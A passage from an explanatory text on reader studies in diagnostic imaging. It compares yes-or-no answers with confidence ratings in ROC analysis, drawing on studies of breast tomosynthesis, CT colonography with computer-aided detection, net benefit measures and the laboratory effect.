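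Some researchers collect the answers in a way that guarantees they agree. *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, by Gallas, Chen and colleagues, describes VIPER, a set of five reader studies of mammography led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The radiologists first answered the question "Would you recall this patient?" They then gave a score on one of two 101-point scales, one for recalled patients and the other for the rest. Together the scales form a single ranking with 202 levels, in which every recalled patient ranks above every patient not recalled, so the binary point must lie on the rating curve. This design prevents reversals and shows which point on each curve reflects real decisions, but it can't reveal a conflict between the two kinds of answer.

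### When the scale changes the size of an improvement

Agreement at one point doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of answer will give the same result in a comparison of two methods. Gur's group showed this in 2010 with digital breast tomosynthesis, a technique that produces images of thin slices through the breast. The group had already compared it with ordinary digital mammography in *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Gur, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), in which eight radiologists read 125 examinations, 35 of them with verified cancer. For the 2010 study, eight radiologists read 77 examinations with mammography alone and with mammography plus tomosynthesis, and the group analyzed both their yes-or-no answers and their ratings from 0 to 100.

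Adding tomosynthesis raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.90 based on the yes-or-no answers (a gain of 0.12 when calculated from unrounded AUCs), and from 0.89 to 0.96 based on the ratings (a gain of 0.07). The table lists the readers by how many healthy cases they called positive with mammography alone, from most to fewest.

| Reader | FPF, mammography alone | FPF, with tomosynthesis | TPF, mammography alone | TPF, with tomosynthesis | Gain in binary AUC | Gain in rating AUC |
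|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
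| Average | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Gur's group found that the discrepancy between the scales depended on each reader's binary operating point, as the table shows. Readers 3, 5, 8 and 2 called at most a fifth of the healthy cases positive with mammography alone, and their average gain was 0.09 on both scales. The other four called nearly a third or more of the healthy cases positive, and their average gain was 0.14 by yes-or-no answers but less than 0.05 by ratings. The whole difference between the scales therefore comes from these four more lenient readers, all of whom became much stricter when they had tomosynthesis.

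The binary answers gave stronger statistical evidence of a difference than the ratings did, although the paper's abstract appears to say the opposite. The abstract describes the standardized differences in average AUC (the differences divided by their standard errors) as smaller with binary answers, but the results table gives 5.00 for binary answers and 2.73 for ratings. The table must be right about the size, because the readers' individual standardized differences also average 2.32 with binary answers and 1.64 with ratings. The abstract may say "smaller" because the group subtracted the combined method's AUC from that of mammography alone, which makes the values −5.00 and −2.73, and −5.00 is the lower number. The stronger evidence came from a larger gain in AUC with binary answers, since the standard errors implied by the table are nearly equal, at about 0.023 and 0.025.

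### Better diagnosis or a moved threshold

Reader 6 is the hardest to interpret. The fractions in the table fit 23 positive and 54 negative examinations. With mammography alone, this reader called 21 of the 23 positive cases and 27 of the 54 negative cases positive. With tomosynthesis, those counts fell to 19 and 5. The binary area rose by 0.16, from 0.71 to 0.87, while the rating area rose by 0.02 or 0.03, depending on rounding, from 0.88 to 0.91.

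The reader may mainly have moved the threshold. A normal-distribution curve with an area of 0.88 that passes through the reader's mammography point would have a TPF of about 0.72 at an FPF of 0.09. If the reader had become that strict with mammography alone, the binary area would have risen from 0.71 to about 0.81. On this estimate, roughly two-thirds of the binary gain required no new images. The rest corresponds to two or three more positive cases caught at the new threshold, which could easily be chance in a set of 23.

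The ratings also suggest that this reader could already have been stricter. With mammography alone, using ratings added 0.17 to the area under the curve. If every yes case ranked above every no case, rating the no cases could have added at most 0.02, because the reader had said no to only two positive cases. The other 0.15 or more came from the order of the yes cases. Among those, a positive case had at least an 83% chance of ranking above a negative one. The reader therefore said yes to many healthy women but rated most of them as less suspicious than the women with disease. In the five-level example, by contrast, most of the extra area came from patients the reader had called healthy.

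The other interpretation is that the change of threshold was itself a benefit of tomosynthesis. Overlapping tissue can look like a mass on a mammogram, and images of thin slices separate the layers. A reader who can see that a shadow is harmless has good reason not to call it positive. If readers did the same in the clinic, many women would avoid further tests, and a rating area that hardly changed would not reflect that benefit. The group leans toward this interpretation. They recommend making the reader's operating point a primary consideration in study design, while accepting that ratings generally give more detailed information about the methods.

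Both interpretations can be true because they concern different questions. The ratings suggest that tomosynthesis did little to improve reader 6's ability to separate diseased from healthy cases, while the binary answers show that the reader made different decisions with it. Whether patients would benefit depends partly on whether the reader used the same threshold in the experiment as in practice. A radiologist who calls half the healthy cases positive in an enriched laboratory set probably recalls far fewer women in the clinic, which would leave fewer false alarms for tomosynthesis to prevent. The benefit also depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. The binary formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, so reader 6's two additional misses count for little against 22 fewer false alarms.

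A change in threshold can't explain the improvement in most of the other readers. Readers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8 caught more of the positive cases and made fewer false positive calls, and reader 2 caught more without making more false positive calls. No reader can do that by moving along a single ROC curve. The evidence that these six readers diagnosed better therefore doesn't depend on ratings, though the size of the gain may.

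The same ambiguity arises when AI replaces tomosynthesis as the aid, because software can also make readers stricter or more lenient.

The binary area can stay stable when readers move their threshold. In VIPER's screening studies, radiologists recalled more readily when the share of cancers among the cases was higher. With digital mammography, as that share rose from 10.6% to 45.6%, average sensitivity increased from 0.68 to 0.75 and specificity fell from 0.61 to 0.53. The rating AUC hardly changed, from 0.70 to 0.71, and neither did the binary area, from 0.645 to 0.64, because the gain in sensitivity nearly offset the loss of specificity. The binary formula is misleading when the threshold moves across a part of the curve where either sensitivity or specificity changes much faster than the other, as happened with reader 6.

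### Operating points that no reader used

Ratings can also mislead when readers' threshold for recall moves. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists read mammograms with no limit on recalls, and again with limits of 15% and 10% of cases. With no limit, their median recall rate was 25%. From no limit to the 10% limit, median specificity rose from 0.81 to 0.95 and median sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.55. The rating AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75, but it should have stayed the same if it were independent of the threshold.

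The readers' skill probably hadn't changed. An equal-spread normal curve through the median values for free recall (FPF 0.19, TPF 0.80) predicts a TPF of 0.53 at an FPF of 0.05, close to the observed median of 0.55. The readers therefore seem to have moved along one curve, even though the area calculated from their ratings shrank. This could happen if readers gave useful ratings only to findings they intended to recall, so that a stricter limit left more patients tied at the bottom of the scale. The area from the binary formula also fell, from about 0.81 to 0.75, and at the 10% limit the rating area was no higher than the binary one. These figures are medians across readers and the curve is an assumption, but the results suggest that a stable threshold matters even in a study that uses ratings.

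The comparison is also a rare check on a virtual operating point. The smooth curve predicted reasonably well what the readers did when they had to be stricter. A straight line from the free-recall point to the lower-left corner would have predicted a TPF of only 0.21 at an FPF of 0.05. Such predictions depend heavily on how the analyst draws the curve between the observed points.

Virtual operating points are useful to a screening program considering a change in its recall rate, because they correspond to policies the program could adopt. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) described the design of ROCS, a Dutch study of the trade-off between recall and detection. Radiologists in the screening program made their usual recall recommendations and entered a malignancy score on a separate tablet. *Finding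 the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* reports that the scores gave an AUC of 0.91. The study concluded that the radiologists were working at an appropriate point on the curve and that the program did not need to revise its target of recalling fewer than 2.5% of women.

Reader studies without a yes-or-no question yield many virtual operating points but don't record the real one. *Methods for identifying changes in radiologists' behavioral operating point* (2001) proposes a way to infer from each radiologist's ratings where that radiologist would have acted. The aim was to study how computer-aided diagnosis of lung cancer shifted radiologists' decisions and to calculate costs and benefits at a realistic threshold. This inference is less reliable than a direct answer, and asking whether the radiologist would act adds little work to each case.

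### Changing the number of levels

The number of levels on a rating scale may matter less than the choice between a rating and a yes-or-no answer. In *Effects of the continuous and discrete confidence rating scales* (2005), Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which eight radiologists and two fellows had rated, from 1 to 100, how likely breast masses were to be malignant. The readers had compared 253 pairs of mammograms taken at different times, 138 with malignant masses and 115 with benign ones, first without and then with computer-aided diagnosis. Hadjiiski and colleagues grouped the ratings into 5, 10 and 20 levels and recalculated the areas under the ROC curve.

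| Levels | Average AUC without computer aid | Average AUC with computer aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.788 | 0.845 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.785 | 0.844 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.056 |

The number of levels on the scale made almost no difference to the areas under the curve or to the gain from the computer aid, and the gain was statistically significant on every scale. An index based on only part of the curve was nearly as stable, rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 with the aid whichever scale the analysts used.

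This is good evidence that five levels can preserve the average result of a characterisation task with ten readers, but weaker evidence about how readers would answer if they had only five levels to choose from. Grouping existing ratings creates ties but otherwise keeps the order of the readers' original answers. Readers who use a five-level scale from the start may divide their suspicion differently, attach meanings to the labels, or spend less time on each answer. The experiment also didn't test fewer than five levels, and the area under the curve can change most between five levels and two.

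Rockette, Gur and Metz had already compared continuous with discrete confidence judgments in 1992, and Berbaum and colleagues had compared discrete ratings with subjective probabilities in 2002. Berbaum and colleagues suspected that readers given a 100-point scale use a few favorite values, with some scatter. If they do, grouping the answers removes mostly noise. An area that stays stable after grouping therefore doesn't show that readers could distinguish 100 degrees of suspicion.

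In *Rating scales for observer performance studies*, Nishikawa, Jiang and Metz (2010) collected answers on two scales from the same readers instead of grouping one set of ratings. Eight radiologists read 300 screening mammograms, 66 of them with cancer, before and after seeing the marks made by computer-aided detection software. They assessed each case with BI-RADS, the standard American reporting categories for mammograms, and rated each suspicious lesion from 1 (no evidence in favor of recall) to 9 (overwhelming evidence).

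The AUCs were similar on the two scales, but their confidence intervals were substantially narrower on the nine-point scale. The radiologists were told to read as they would in the clinic, and they differed in how much of the BI-RADS scale they used. Two used only categories 0 (needs more imaging), 1 (normal) and 2 (benign finding). Three used the full scale but chose categories 3, 4 and 5 sparingly, and the other three used the full scale freely. For readers who rarely or never chose the higher categories, the clinical scale was little finer than yes or no, and the analysts had to rely on a fitted model for most of the ROC curve's shape. The narrower intervals on the nine-point scale support the argument of Wagner and colleagues that coarse scales reduce precision. However, the scales differed in more than the number of levels, since one applied to the whole case and the other to individual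 lesions.

### Grading the cases that look negative

Readers often give a zero to every case in which they see nothing, so a scale from 0 to 100 may have far fewer useful levels than it appears to. These cases tie and leave the ROC curve with no observed points between the reader's lowest rating above zero and the upper-right corner. A straight line across the gap treats the zeros as giving no information about which of these cases have disease. A fitted curve usually bends above the line, which assumes that some of the tied cases looked more suspicious than others. In the five-level example, giving the same score to every case the reader answered "no" would reduce the empirical area under the curve from 0.843 to 0.781.

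Bullen, Koo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Diagnostic Accuracy Results*, examined two studies that had used different procedures to encourage readers to make further distinctions among the units of analysis in which they hadn't identified the condition. Bullen and colleagues analyzed each study twice, once with the additional scores and once with a zero for every one of these units. They then compared how much of the ROC graph the observed points covered, and how far the area under a fitted curve differed from the empirical area.

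The additional scores improved the coverage for every curve in both studies. In one study, they reduced the median difference between the fitted and empirical areas from 0.033 to 0.011, a statistically significant change. In the other, the two methods already agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.003 without the additional scores and 0.006 with them. A difference of 0.033 is large enough to matter, because it comes from the choice of statistical method alone and is more than half the gain from computer aid that Hadjiiski and colleagues found.

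Closer agreement between the methods makes the area more robust, but it doesn't show that readers can rank the apparently negative cases by their chance of disease. If readers scored those cases at random, the new points would tend to fall along the straight line that had previously crossed the gap. A curve fitted to them might then move closer to that line, and the two areas would agree better even though the scores contained no information. The AUC within the no cases, a_no, is a more direct test of this ability.

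Prompting may also have limits. According to *On the shape of the population ROC curve*, a lack of observed points near the upper-right corner may result from occult abnormalities, meaning disease that is present but doesn't show on the image. The image gives readers no basis for grading such cases.

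## What confidence scores did to the results of a CT colonography study

When readers give no grade to cases that look normal, the choice of analysis can reverse a study's result. This happened with software for CT colonography, a scan that radiologists use to search the bowel for polyps, which can turn into cancer. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, Halligan, Altman and colleagues (2006) had ten qualified radiologists with no special expertise in colonography read scans from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps. The radiologists read the scans with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks possible polyps. The team wanted US approval for the software, so they had to use the AUC as their main outcome.

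The readers reported each patient as normal or abnormal and gave each suspected polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100. They were told to give scores of 25 and above to findings they were confident about, and 1 to 24 to abnormalities that were probably something else. The highest score in a patient became that patient's rating.

Mallett and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original trial, compared the confidence scores with the yes-or-no answers in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*. They say the order of the readings was randomized, but according to the 2006 report, the readers worked first without CAD and then with it two months later. If the 2006 report is right, practice could explain part of the readers' improvement, but not why two analyses of the same readings gave different results.

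### Scores of zero

The readers scored only what they believed were polyps, because a normal colon contains many irregularities that might be polyps and scoring them all was impractical. When readers believed they had found a polyp, they usually gave it a high score. Patients with no marked polyp had no score, so the data manager or statistician entered a zero for them.

Zero was therefore every reader's most common score, and the other scores formed a separate group higher up the scale. Mallett and colleagues compare this pattern to rainfall records, in which many days have no rain and the others have varying amounts. Rainfall models often have two parts, one for whether it rains and one for how much. Standard programs for fitting ROC curves have no separate part for the zeros. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't turn the spike at zero into the normal distribution these programs assume,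 because the patients who scored zero would still all have the same score.

The higher scores were also hard to interpret. Larger polyps tended to get higher scores, so a score may partly have measured how easy the polyp was to see. Mallett and colleagues also cite a 1990 article by Harrington, in which radiologists gave ten different meanings for "high confidence", including that the image was good and that the finding was familiar.

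### Curves drawn where there were no data

Without CAD, the median reader scored a false positive in only two of 47 patients, an FPF of 0.043. All of that reader's points except the upper-right corner therefore lie in the leftmost 4% of the graph. The rest of a fitted curve is extrapolation, and its shape depends on the program used to fit it. The table gives the areas under the curve that Mallett and colleagues obtained for five readers working without CAD. The second program, PROPROC, uses a version of the normal model whose curve can't fall below the diagonal.

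| Reader | Empirical AUC | Conventional normal curve | PROPROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| 4 | not calculated | not calculated | 1 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.641 |

Reader 2's area differs by 0.215 between the two methods, about three times the 0.07 that Mallett and colleagues give as the typical difference between two tests in published studies. If reader 2 had the usual two false positives, the empirical area of 0.737 means they found about half of the patients with polyps. The conventional area of 0.952 would ordinarily suggest a reader who hardly ever confuses patients with polyps and patients without them. Reader 5 did better than chance by the empirical method but worse than chance by the conventional curve, which must have dipped below the diagonal somewhere. The conventional curves also had standard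 errors 1.5 to 2.6 times as large as the empirical ones.

Reader 4 had no false positives without CAD, and the conventional program could not fit a curve. PROPROC gave a perfect area of 1, although the reader had missed patients and later found them with CAD. Statisticians call such data degenerate. *Degenerate ROC curves*, a chapter from the same online textbook as the search model, uses the example of an observer who catches 75 of 100 diseased patients and makes no false positives, so the only operating point is an FPF of 0 and a TPF of 0.75. Normal curves with areas of 0.75, 0.90 and 1 all pass through that point, and the chapter rejects all three as unreasonable. Like the contaminated model, it uses a straight line from the point to the upper-right corner, which gives an area of 0.875, the lowest performance consistent with the data.

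Reader 4 was not unusual. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) report in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that the data were degenerate for five of the ten readers because there were so few false positives.

### More polyps found, smaller areas

The next table shows how the same five readers' results changed when they used CAD. The changes in binary area follow from those in sensitivity and specificity. The last column gives the direction of the change in fitted area that Mallett and colleagues report.

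| Reader | Sensitivity, percentage points | Specificity, percentage points | Binary area | Fitted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | +0.020 | rose |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | +0.030 | fell |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | +0.055 | fell |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | +0.045 | fell |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | +0.065 | rose |

With CAD, readers 2 and 3 each identified about 13 more of the 60 patients with polyps, but their areas under the fitted ROC curve fell. Reader 1 identified no more patients with polyps than without CAD, yet had one of the largest gains in area.

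Reader 4's area fell from 1 to 0.84 because the curve without CAD was perfect, and with CAD this reader made two false positives, despite finding more patients with polyps. For readers 2 and 3, the fitted areas without CAD were far above the empirical ones, so they could drop a lot once additional false positives added points further to the right. Their empirical areas probably rose. Only marked patients had scores above zero, so the empirical area could be well below the binary one only if false positives tended to get higher scores than true positives.

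### Two false positives

In Reader 4's reading with CAD, the two false positives had scores of 40 and 50, and the reported area was 0.84. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the area rose to 0.96. With scores of 20 and 70 it was 0.92. They present this as evidence that a couple of patients can dominate the result, but the direction of the change is a more serious problem. Raising the scores of patients without polyps cannot improve a reader's ranking of patients and may worsen it, so it can never increase the empirical area. Here it could lower that area by at most 0.043, because the two false positives are in only 120 of the 2,820 possible pairs of a patient with polyps and a patient without.

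The likely explanation is the slope of the curve where the observations end. When the false positives score 40 and 50, most true positives score higher, so the observed points rise along the left edge of the graph and level off, and a fitted curve continues at that flatter slope. When both false positives score 70, more true positives score lower than they do. The points are still rising steeply at the last observed FPF, so the fitted curve keeps rising beyond it.

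An invented example shows how much the slope affects the area under the curve. Suppose the last observed point has an FPF of 0.043 and a TPF of 0.60. On the stretched axes that Swets used, a normal curve through this point is a straight line, but the point alone doesn't determine its slope. With the same yes-or-no decisions by the reader, the area is 0.84 if the slope is 0.5, 0.92 if it is 1, and 0.95 if it is 2.

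### How far the criticism reaches

Mallett and colleagues chose the five readers because they illustrated the problems best, so the tables don't show how often a fitted area moves in the opposite direction from the binary one. The underlying difficulty is more common. Half of the ten readers had degenerate data, and Mallett and colleagues cite two other colonography studies, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Petrick and colleagues, that avoided the standard analysis because the scores weren't normally distributed. Using more experienced readers wouldn't necessarily remove the difficulty. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, compared the ten readers with 16 experienced ones on 102 patients whose scans both groups had read. The experienced readers had an average specificity of 91% without CAD, which would still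 leave about nine-tenths of the horizontal axis without observations.

The readers didn't use scores of 1 to 24, which also limits the conclusion. If they had scored doubtful findings as instructed, the curves would have had more points to the right. The study is therefore good evidence against scoring only the findings that readers mark, but weaker evidence against asking for one rating per patient, since a reader who has to rate every patient can't leave most of them blank.

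Mallett and colleagues also argue that only 15% to 47% of the patients contributed to each reader's curve, because patients given a score of zero add nothing to its shape. The objection is fair for the fitted curves but not for the empirical area, which compares every patient with polyps to every patient without and counts zeros in both comparisons and ties. If a reader marks 30 of the 60 patients with polyps and 2 of the 47 without, 2,760 of the 2,820 pairs include at least one zero.

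| Patient with polyps | Patient without polyps | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | Zero | 1,350 | 1 |
| Zero | Zero | 1,350 | ½ |
| Zero | Scored | 60 | 0 |
| Scored | Scored | 60 | depends on the scores |

At least one patient has a score of zero in 98% of the pairs, so the area must lie between 0.718 and 0.739 whatever scores the reader gives the other patients. The empirical areas of readers 1, 2 and 3 are all within these limits. The binary area is 0.729, so the 100-point scale can move the empirical area by only about 0.01 in either direction. For readers like these, the empirical method avoids the distortion of the fitted curves but adds almost no information to sensitivity and specificity. As the earlier decomposition showed, a substantial gain would require grading the patients who looked normal.

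It is harder to say whether CAD made the readers better at finding polyps or only more willing to report them. On the 102 shared patients, Boone and colleagues found that the ten readers' average sensitivity rose from 39.1% to 53.2% with CAD, while specificity fell from 94.1% to 88.0%. An equal-spread normal curve through the values without CAD predicts 54% sensitivity at 88.0% specificity, so on that assumption the readers could have done as well without CAD by becoming more lenient. If the patients with polyps had 1.65 times the spread of the healthy ones, as in the fit to the 1989 observer, the predicted sensitivity would be 48%. If readers could only have guessed about the patients they had not marked, it would be 43%. At the same specificity, CAD could therefore have added anywhere from zero to 10 percentage points of sensitivity, depending on a part of the curve that nobody observed.

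Mallett and colleagues argue that a change of threshold is relevant. They point out that a microscope also changes the threshold at which a doctor can detect abnormal cells. The comparison is apt if the software draws attention to polyps that readers had overlooked, since even a lenient reader can't report a polyp they never noticed. It is less apt if the software's marks mainly persuade readers to report irregularities they had already seen and dismissed. Readers were supposed to score those dismissed irregularities, and the scores would have helped to separate the two explanations.

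### Asking readers to spread their ratings

One proposed remedy is to train readers to use the whole scale. If readers have degrees of suspicion but round them to 0 or 100 out of habit, training could recover that information and give the curve more points. It could also give readers a shared meaning for "high confidence".

Halligan and colleagues object that such training conflicts with clinical practice, where radiologists usually make yes-or-no decisions, and that readers who see an abnormality are unlikely to report it with low confidence. *Degenerate ROC curves* makes the same objection using the example of an observer who catches 75 of 100 diseased patients. Those 75 cases are obvious, so the observer correctly rates them 5 on a five-level scale. The other 25 look the same as the healthy patients, so the observer rates them all 1. Pressing this observer to use 2, 3 and 4 would mean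 asking them to express doubt about obvious disease. The chapter's author once believed that observers who produced such data were uncooperative, but later abandoned that view.

In the colonography study, the benefit of training would also have depended on which scores the readers spread. In the example with 30 true positives and 2 false positives, spreading the scores of marked polyps affects only 60 pairs, while grading the apparently normal patients would affect 1,350 pairs that are now ties. But if readers have no suspicion about those patients, the grades will be arbitrary. Training is therefore defensible only when researchers can show that the additional grades are related to disease, and a smoother distribution of scores doesn't show this.

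Another remedy is to calculate the area under only part of the curve, such as specificities between 75% and 100%. This excludes the extrapolation farthest from the data, but the limits are arbitrary and can change which reader appears best. Even within that range, more than four-fifths of the curve's width would lie beyond the last observed point for a reader with an FPF of 0.043.

### Net benefit as an alternative

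Halligan and colleagues propose analyzing the yes-or-no decisions directly and stating how much a missed patient matters compared with a false alarm. Their measure is

net benefit = Δsensitivity + Δspecificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

The Δ terms are the changes in sensitivity and specificity with the new method, and p is the prevalence of the condition in the population where the method will be used. W is the number of additional false positives that would be acceptable in exchange for finding one more patient with the condition.

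On average, the ten readers gained 14.1 percentage points in sensitivity and lost 6.1 in specificity. In 1,000 people screened, 250 of whom have polyps, that means about 35 more patients found and about 46 more false positives among the other 750. If W is 6, the false positives offset 7.6 of the patients found, leaving a net gain of 27.6 patients, or 11% of the 250 with polyps. Boone and colleagues, who averaged over readers by a more elaborate method, report 11.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 18.9%. For the experienced readers the figure was 3.2%, and the interval included zero.

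The result requires a value for W, but no confidence scores or fitted curve. In a later study of 16 experienced readers, Halligan's group set W at 3 after discussion with clinical colleagues. With polyps in 25% of patients, this value gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, so net benefit equals the change in Youden's index.

The group also tried to measure W. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals a choice between standard CT colonography and a version with 10 percentage points more sensitivity but lower specificity. For polyps, the median participant accepted a 15-point fall in specificity, which Boone and colleagues converted to 6 false positives per additional patient found. The median was 22 false positives among patients and 6 among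 professionals. For cancer, the combined group's median was 2,250 false positives per additional patient found. Boone and colleagues got the combined figure of 6 for polyps by applying the 15-point fall to everyone screened. Applying it only to people without polyps, as in the net benefit formula, gives 4.5.

The table shows how W affects the result for the ten readers, again with polyps in 25% of patients. The last column applies the formula to a policy of sending everyone for colonoscopy without reading a scan, which would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

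| W | Net benefit of CAD, % | Net benefit of colonoscopy for everyone, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2 | −221.4 |
| 3 | 8.0 | −33.2 |
| 4.5 | 10.0 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 22 | 13.3 | 48.1 |

CAD has a positive net benefit whenever the weight W is above about 1.3, so the conclusion that it helped these readers doesn't depend on the exact weight. But at the weight of 6 that Boone and colleagues used, giving everyone a colonoscopy has an even higher net benefit. The readers missed so many patients that almost any shift toward calling more patients positive would raise net benefit. A positive net benefit therefore doesn't establish that the software improved detection, because telling readers to report more doubtful findings might have worked as well.

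People disagree about W, so *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends plotting the result over a range of reasonable values. Halligan and colleagues still consider the AUC useful early in a test's development, especially for tests that need no subjective interpretation, but prefer net benefit once the clinical use is known. The net benefit calculation still assumes that readers would set the same threshold in the clinic as in the study.

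## Laboratory readings compared with clinical practice

Researchers can test whether radiologists read the same way in a study as in the clinic by asking them to reread cases they have already reported in practice. If the setting makes no difference, the two sets of decisions should disagree only as often as when a radiologist reads the same case twice in the same setting.

### Radiologists re-reading their own cases

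*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) compared nine experienced radiologists' recall decisions in the laboratory with their original decisions in the clinic. In the laboratory, each read an enriched set of screening mammograms, which mixed cases they had personally reported in the clinic with cases that none of the nine had read there. The radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic (P = 0.035) and varied less from one another (P < 0.01). *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011), a survey of research on how study conditions affect readings, reports that both sensitivity and specificity were higher in the clinic. A different threshold therefore can't fully explain the difference in performance.

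The radiologists' performance changed in the laboratory even though recall is a yes-or-no decision and they used the clinical BI-RADS categories. Replacing a 100-point scale with a yes-or-no question therefore removes one artificial feature of a reader study but leaves the others. In this study, about a quarter of the laboratory cases showed cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Boone and colleagues add that radiologists often read study cases at unsocial hours, on top of their normal work. If such conditions lower readers' accuracy, they also bias a comparison with an AI system working alone, because the system's output doesn't depend on where or when the radiologists read.

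Memory of the earlier reading probably had little effect. In another study from the review, eight radiologists re-read mammograms they had reported 14 to 36 months before. Seven recognized none of them, and the eighth recognized one but then reported it incorrectly.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They gave ten expert readers from an Australian screening program 200 mammograms each that the reader had reported on in the previous five years. In both the test and the clinic, the readers either returned the woman to routine screening or recalled her and rated the finding as equivocal, suspicious or malignant. Median accuracy, measured with a version of the AUC based on a rating for each breast, was higher in the test sets than in the clinic. Three readers did significantly better in the test sets, and none did significantly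 worse. Median sensitivity was also higher in the test sets, though not significantly, and specificity was nearly the same.

The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases could have produced the rise in sensitivity. They aimed for 10 cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and 10 that the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at 50% however good the reader is. A reader with an 80% chance of catching any cancer on any reading would catch about 16 of those 20 on a second reading, so sensitivity would appear to rise from 50% to 80% without any change in the reader or the setting. Real missed cancers are harder to detect than average, so the true effect would be smaller. But when five other experts read one of these sets, their median sensitivity was still 70%. A set made up mostly of cancers caught in the clinic would create the opposite bias and make laboratory performance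 look worse.

Soh and colleagues also measured how closely each reader's answers matched across settings, using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1. W was 0.72 when the readers worked at their usual workplace, 0.73 in a laboratory and 0.69 in a laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. Two readings under identical laboratory conditions gave 0.77, so changing the setting added only a little to the differences between an expert's own repeated readings. Agreement was weaker than it appears from these values, because W for two readings is (1 + r)/2, where r is the rank correlation, and unrelated answers would give about 0.5. A W of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and 0.77 to about 0.54. Agreement also varied by reader, and Soh and colleagues recommend using a good number of experts to reproduce the clinical situation. The results give less support to a study that draws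 conclusions about one reader.

The direction of the laboratory effect remains unsettled. In a study from 2000 that Boone and colleagues reviewed, 27 mammogram readers had higher sensitivity and specificity in routine practice than on a test set of 120 cases. Soh and colleagues point out that radiologists in that study had ultrasound and magnified images in the clinic but not in the test, and that those in *The "laboratory" effect* had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. Missing information can clearly affect performance. Two specialists staging cancers with endoscopic ultrasound did worse in a research setting, but improved significantly once they could see the clinical information. Miglioretti and colleagues (2017) describe earlier research as inconsistent on whether radiologists who do well on test sets also do well in practice, possibly because the studies were small and their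 test sets were built differently.

### When readers expect more disease

Disease is usually far more common in reader studies than in practice. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, puts the rate of cancers in a breast screening program at perhaps 0.5%. When targets are rare, people generally miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms, mostly because they raise their threshold for reporting one, but also because they give up sooner when they find nothing.

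Boone and colleagues screened 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that varied the share of abnormal cases. In one, which used only 24 cases, six readers' sensitivity for blood clots on lung angiograms rose from 60% to 75% when the share of abnormal cases rose from 20% to 60%. In a much larger experiment, published in 2003, 14 readers interpreted chest radiographs in which the share with a given abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%, and their AUCs did not change significantly.

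Readers' ratings can change even when the AUC is stable. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment to see whether prevalence affected readers' confidence. Boone and colleagues report that it did, but contradict themselves about the direction. Their table shows that readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when only 2% of cases had one. Their text says that confidence rose with prevalence. Either direction is possible, since *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes some experiments in which rare targets made observers stricter and others in which they made observers more lenient. The direction can depend on whether observers are told after each case if they were right.

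A reader's ratings can shift while the AUC stays nearly the same. Suppose the reader in the five-level example expects little disease and lowers every rating by one level, except for the 1s, which can go no lower. If an analyst still counts 4 and 5 as positive, TPF falls from 0.66 to 0.40 and FPF from 0.12 to 0.04. The empirical AUC falls only from 0.843 to 0.827, because the order of the cases is unchanged apart from new ties at the bottom. With ratings, the total area is therefore much more robust to such shifts than any particular point on the curve. An analyst who presents a cut on the scale from an enriched study as a clinical threshold loses most of that robustness.

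Boone and colleagues caution that many studies use a proportion of abnormal cases well above 28%. In half of the 12 studies they reviewed, between 50% and 100% of cases were abnormal. The VIPER studies went up to 45.6%, and their AUC also stayed nearly steady.

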